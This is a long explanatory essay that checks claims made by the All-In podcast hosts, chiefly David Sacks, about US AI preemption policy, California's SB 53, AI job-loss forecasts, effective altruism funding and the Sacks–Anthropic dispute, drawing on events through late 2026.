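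Sacks mentioned this side of the policy in the recap, saying that the government would monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". The plan was therefore not simply anti-safety, but it put no duties on AI companies. They took part in the testing by agreement, and the administration wanted to learn what their models could do without requiring them to act on the results.

### California's SB 53

California did put duties on developers when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1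 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

The October episode gave listeners a confused picture of SB 53. Calacanis said developers would have to "go to the government to release a new model", but the law contains no approval step. He also wondered what "safety" could mean, and Sacks listed cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control of a model, but called the terms "quite nebulous". Friedberg compared the law to making every factory report on its risk of a nuclear explosion. The comparison fails because SB 53 doesn't cover every company that uses AI, only the handful that train the largest models, which are the companies most likely to have dangerous ones.

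Sacks conceded that one such law would be mere "red tape". He objected that 50 states would each write their own, with different definitions and deadlines, and that this would be "a trap for startups". His prediction that the laws would differ has some support. New York adopted a similar law that December and gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, against California's 15 days. His claim about start-ups is weak, at least for SB 53. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under that law, and few start-ups can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

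His better example was a 2024 Colorado law that made both developers and users of AI responsible for preventing "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. Sacks described a lender whose AI looked only at credit ratings and finances. If the results still disadvantaged a protected group, he said, the state could prosecute the company that made the model, even though the model's answers had been true. He concluded that developers would have to build "a new DEI layer" into their models. That overstated the law, which required reasonable care and documentation from developers, not equal results. But the law did cover small companies, and much of it was so unclear that the state postponed it before it took effect.

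Palihapitiya wanted "a complete moratorium" while Washington wrote one set of rules. He argued that California's separate emission standards had done great damage to car makers, and that 50 standards would be far worse. The history supports his argument less than he thought, because car makers have faced two standards at most. Congress preempted the states on car emissions, but it let California apply for permission to set stricter standards and let other states copy them.

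Friedberg preferred to punish harm after it happens, and noted that hacking is already illegal. Sacks made the same point about discrimination. Punishing harm afterward is reasonable for ordinary harms, but it works less well for a catastrophe, when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

Only Calacanis defended the states. He said he was "torn", because Americans can choose to live under the laws they like, and because presidents of both parties had taken too much power. But he disliked the Colorado law too, and in the end trusted Sacks to "come up with something good".

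### How the December order works

Republican leaders in the House tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December for lack of votes. Trump acted without Congress on 11 December. The text of his order, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains Sacks's Colorado example in its first section. It then assigns these tasks:

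| Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | List the "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny states on the list certain leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| All agencies | Consider giving grants only to states that don't pass or enforce conflicting AI laws | None |
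| Federal Communications Commission | Begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that alter a model's truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| Sacks and Trump's science adviser | Draft a preemption law for Congress | None |

The order gives Sacks a role in every task except the broadband conditions. He had argued for preemption on his podcast and within the White House, and would now advise the Justice Department on which states to sue.

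A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when Congress legislates, or when an agency uses powers that Congress gave it. The task force can only ask judges to strike state laws down. One of its grounds is that states may not unduly burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states. The First Amendment is a more promising argument against laws that force companies to publish statements. The funding conditions could also be challenged, because Congress, which controls federal spending, did not attach them to the money.

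Sacks defended the order five days later in Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025). When Hewitt, a conservative radio host who teaches law, introduced the order as one that preempted the states, Sacks replied that it was "not the preemption itself" but "a roadmap", and that Congress would have to pass a law. He said the government would be selective about its court cases and rely on the First Amendment and interstate commerce.

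Sacks described the order's exceptions as broader than they were. He told Hewitt that the administration would not challenge the states in some areas, such as child safety and local decisions on data centres, and that the order listed them. The order does list those areas, along with the states' own use of AI, but the list limits only the bill that Sacks was to help draft, not the task force.

Sacks also made two arguments that partly conflict. He warned that companies would have to file reports in 50 states under 50 definitions. He then told conservative governors that California's laws would become the national standard, because almost all the major AI companies are there, and that only Trump could protect them from it. If California does set the standard, most companies will follow its rules everywhere, and the differences between state laws matter less. The remaining objection is that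 the wrong state is setting the standard, which is a political complaint and explains the urgency better than the paperwork does.

### What became of preemption

A year later, the states still had their AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement among the main federal attempts to override them, "none of them a statute". In the framework, published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

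Colorado was the administration's clearest success. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Colorado's politicians had been trying to revise the law since before Trump's order, so the lawsuits probably sped up changes that were already under way.

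The FTC was almost four months late and produced only a proposal. In July it warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's answers to satisfy state law could be deceiving consumers, as Law360 reports in *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Its main target was the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

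In August the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The ban was not the kind of burdensome paperwork that Sacks had described to Hewitt. A federal judge refused to block it in September, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

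Congress later came closer to pairing limits on state AI laws with federal requirements, a bargain the 2025 moratorium had lacked. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*) and undergo audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. One safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

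The same pair's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan went further and proposed making the federal rules a floor. That would end Sacks's version of preemption, since states such as California could keep stricter laws. Trahan's position is getting stronger because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

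### Federal oversight arrives anyway

The administration meanwhile moved some way towards the oversight that Vance had mocked in Paris. Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the 90-day review plan, which Sacks helped to weaken. Trump signed the weaker version in early June 2026. Basu describes the episode as the first serious challenge to the policy Sacks had helped build, which treated China as the main threat and catastrophic risk as a distraction.

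In mid-September Trump called Huang during a live interview at the All-In Summit and told the cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments under which AI companies would hire outside auditors.

The accord calls for outside auditors, which SB 53 leaves optional. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its commitment risks mainly its reputation and its standing with the White House, while California can fine a company that breaks its published safety plan.

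## Why did the hosts attack "doomerism" and Anthropic, and were they right?

The hosts opposed most AI regulation partly because they thought the people asking for it exaggerated the dangers. They called this outlook "doomerism", and their sharpest arguments about it in 2025 were over jobs. In the 15 February episode, Calacanis said the country would lose millions of driving jobs within ten years and asked whether it should therefore admit fewer immigrants. Sacks replied that nobody knew that millions of jobs would go, and that AI was so far "a better search engine" that also helped teenagers cheat on essays.

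Sacks expected new technology to make workers more productive, change parts of their jobs, and eliminate some jobs entirely. He thought the first two effects would outweigh the third, as they had before. Ravikant added that many of the driving jobs Calacanis worried about had not existed before Uber. Historically, they are right about the total number of jobs, but that is less reassuring for a particular driver.

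### Amodei's warning and Sacks's version of it

On 28 May Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The hosts responded three days later in All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. Sacks criticised anyone who would say that "50% of white collar jobs are gonna be lost within two years", calling the claim unknowable and an attempt to grab headlines.

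Sacks misstated Amodei's forecast. He dropped "entry-level", turned "could" into a certainty and cut the outer limit from five years to two. The two years may come from another remark in the interview, that companies could move from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them in "a couple of years or less". Sacks had a point about false precision, since Amodei gave Axios no calculation behind his numbers, but the forecast he attacked was much stronger than the one Amodei made.

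Friedberg replied that if AI lets one engineer write 20 to 50 times as much software, each dollar of salary might return 20 times its value instead of twice. Companies that can earn that much, he argued, will spend more, so they will hire more people.

This works only if customers want enough of the extra output. Suppose AI makes an engineer ten times as productive and software gets cheaper. If customers buy 20 times as much, companies need twice as many engineers, but if they buy only five times as much, companies need half as many. The first outcome is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Friedberg assumed that outcome, which is plausible for software, but Calacanis pointed out that there would not be "more driving to be done". Companies can also spend the extra money on chips instead of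 wages.

Sacks borrowed another objection from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that for AI to displace 10–20% of knowledge workers, the economy would have to grow by something like 10% a year. Sacks doubted that anyone believed in such growth. But Amodei did think it possible, and had described to Axios a future in which the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

The hosts also conceded more than their tone suggested. Sacks accepted that AI might eliminate driving and basic customer support jobs, because each consists of one task. Palihapitiya said that AI now did the routine work companies used to give new graduates, who would face a tough market at established firms. That is a mild version of Amodei's warning, although Palihapitiya thought the change was good for productivity and advised graduates to master the tools and join young companies.

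Calacanis went further and attributed 6,000 recent layoffs at Microsoft to AI. Sacks called this "total confirmation bias" and said AI was still at the chatbot stage. Calacanis offered no evidence about Microsoft's reasons, so Sacks had the stronger argument here.

### The job market in 2026

Amodei's forecast has not come close to coming true, but it runs until May 2030, so it has not failed. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The job market was weaker than that rate suggests, because employers cut 6,000 jobs and the rate fell as about 178,000 people left the labour force.

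Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material effect of AI on US unemployment. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* reports that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

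Young workers are the exception. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the others. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, as Palihapitiya had described. Experienced workers show no such gap.

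Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after excluding technology firms and accounting for interest rates and remote work, but the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was common. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, blames a job market in which companies do little hiring or firing.

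Sacks has therefore been right so far about total employment. Amodei may have been right about who would suffer first, though a 19% gap is far short of losing half the jobs.

Amodei has also changed his emphasis. In May 2026 he used the Jevons argument himself, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a worker's time. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". Friedberg had answered the same worry about speed by saying that the benefits would come faster too, but that doesn't help someone who loses a salary before prices fall. By June, Amodei was again warning of lasting job losses and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

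### The case against effective altruism

In the same May episode, Sacks argued that the warnings served a political agenda. He said donors from effective altruism (EA) were part of "a very tightly wound network" with the Biden administration and Anthropic. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and its donors fund much of the work on AI safety. Palihapitiya said the warnings also had a commercial motive.

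| Step in the argument | What is documented | What the hosts inferred |
|---|---|---|
| EA donors fund many overlapping groups | A few donors have given more than $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy is the largest | The groups are fronts for one campaign |
| The aim is global control of computing power | Some of the groups want international limits on training large models | All of them share this aim, and so does Anthropic |
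| Biden's policies matched the aim | Biden ordered safety reporting, set up a testing institute and restricted chip exports | EA beliefs drove these policies, and worry about China was a cover |
| Biden's staff joined Anthropic | Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly did | The administration had meant to favour two or three companies |
| Warnings coincide with fundraising | Anthropic raises money often | The company times its warnings to attract investors |

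The evidence for the first step came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps AI-risk organisations. Calacanis put the total at $1.6 billion, while *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) puts it at more than $1 billion. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its own co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sacks spoke as though Karnofsky still handed out the grants, but he had left and joined Anthropic in January 2025, which makes the link to the company closer.

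Sacks missed some stronger evidence. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put about $500 million into it in 2022. Politico reported in 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research institute with large Open Philanthropy grants, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, so EA money did reach people who influenced policy.

The later steps of the argument are much weaker. As evidence of the movement's aim, Sacks said listeners could search for "global compute governance" and see what came up. As evidence of a deal with favoured companies, he said that Biden's order mentioned equity and that Google's image generator had drawn a Black George Washington. But Google is a rival of Anthropic, and the order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests, not to obtain a licence. Chhabra and Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving their government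 jobs, so their moves can't show that Anthropic directed them in those jobs.

Shared funding also doesn't prove that groups coordinate, or that what they say is false. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement top-down, but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister", and that rich people agreeing a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

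In November 2025 Sacks extended the theory to public opinion. He blamed "propaganda money" for a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. But the figure was also low in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), which a campaign aimed at Washington doesn't explain. Friedberg's theory that people in rich countries fear losing what they have might explain it. Adelstein also noted that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the extinction risks that the donors emphasise.

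Palihapitiya's claim about fundraising is hard to test because he gave no dates. Anthropic closed large funding rounds in March and September 2025, so almost any warning that year would have come within a few months of one. Telling investors that your product could replace half of all junior staff is also a sales pitch. But Amodei had written about AI safety since at least 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, and in the Axios interview he suggested taxing AI companies' revenue at perhaps 3%. Sacks himself thought Anthropic's leaders believed the warnings "all the time".

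### Was the bioweapon warning discredited?

Sacks's best chance to prove a pattern of exaggeration was an older warning. He said Anthropic had once publicised a Claude output that a bioterrorist could supposedly use, that this led to the Bletchley Park summit, and that the output "was discredited".

He named no study, and his account doesn't fit the record. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, but it withheld the dangerous answers, so there was no published output to discredit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had already announced the summit in June. Amodei told the Senate in July that AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks within two or three years, which was a forecast rather than a claim that the threat was imminent.

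Sacks may have had a later experiment in mind. In January 2024 RAND found that teams planning a mock biological attack did not do significantly better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. This was good evidence that the models of 2023 added little, but it didn't test Amodei's forecast about later models. The finding also fits poorly with the theory of a coordinated campaign, because it weakened the warning and RAND published it while receiving money from Open Philanthropy.

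Nine days before the episode, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and did not prove danger, but "discredited" was still wrong.

### The post after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post. He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths.

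Sacks called this a "Goldilocks" situation. He argued that five American companies were competing, so no company or government could control AI alone, and that open models offered "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost". Models still needed people to set their goals and check their work, so he considered predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

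The post answers only forecasts in which a single system suddenly pulls ahead of all competitors, as in a scenario the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. If one company's model had begun improving itself that quickly, rivals could not have kept overtaking it, so Sacks could reasonably conclude that this had not happened yet. But *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of that kind in 2025, put it in 2027. Other researchers, such as Paul Christiano, had long expected progress to be spread across many companies and still feared that people would lose control. The closeness of rival models also has no bearing on whether someone could misuse one, or on the job losses that Amodei had said could take until 2030 to appear.

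Sacks also treated the distance between companies as evidence about their speed. Runners can stay close together while all of them run fast.

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz blamed a botched launch for the disappointment with GPT-5. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement over GPT-4 in earlier models such as o1 and o3, so the last step looked small. He feared that officials in Washington would conclude that progress had stopped. He did not think GPT-5 had changed Sacks's mind, because Sacks had been saying the same thing since he joined the administration. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* also argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old instead of with GPT-4.

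Results soon supported these critics. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. On FrontierMath, which tests extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecaster expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%.

By late 2026, the claim that AI was overhyped looked badly wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He had been more bullish than most, yet he had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. He also found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, which gives Sacks some support against Amodei. In mathematics research, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counts solutions to 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems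 in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

Sacks's observation about competition has held up better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the 1970s. The leading companies were still closely matched, and both were advancing faster than his post had led readers to expect.

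### The dispute with Anthropic

Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic had begun over the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The show notes for All-In's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* (2025) link to a Semafor article, published the day before the episode, on Anthropic's opposition to Trump's bill. In June, Amodei called the ban too blunt in the New York Times and proposed a federal rule requiring developers to publish their safety tests. In September, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53.

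The quarrel became personal in October, when Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures and not a pile of clothes. He was hopeful about the technology but thought that companies were growing systems they did not fully understand, and he wanted the public to demand more openness from those companies.

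Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark answered that working with start-ups had persuaded Anthropic of the need for a federal standard. A week later, Amodei published a longer statement listing the company's agreements with the administration, including on energy and defence. He argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

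The charge holds only if a rule burdens Anthropic's rivals more than it burdens Anthropic. It fails for start-ups because SB 53 barely affects them. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it in full.

The charge is stronger when applied to medium-sized rivals. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold but only 0.07% from Anthropic. Anthropic had also published a safety policy since 2023, so the law required less new work from it than from a company without one. These advantages are real but small, and the main competitors the law covered, such as Google and Meta, were far richer than Anthropic. Export controls fit the charge better, because Anthropic supported limits on chips that its Chinese competitors needed, but Sacks focused on state laws.

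State legislators had their own reasons for writing bills on deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination, so most of the "frenzy" was not Anthropic's work either. Sacks's favourite example, Colorado's law, dealt with biased decisions rather than catastrophic risk. Yet his main target was Anthropic, which had asked for a narrower kind of law.

### The argument returns in 2026

The hosts discussed Amodei again in August 2026. In September, warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spread through Washington, and the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the backlash against AI as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, according to Basu. Three days later, Trump made his "hoax" remark at their summit. The fundraising theory doesn't explain Coxon's warnings well, because he no longer worked for Anthropic, the company that would have gained. Basu also reports that people inside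 AI companies fear Washington will come to treat any warning about catastrophe as opposition to Trump.

By then some leaders of AI companies were openly discussing a slowdown. Sacks thought a lab could slow down without the government's permission. That is true of one lab acting alone, but a competitor may then overtake it, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to slow down. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down already amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).
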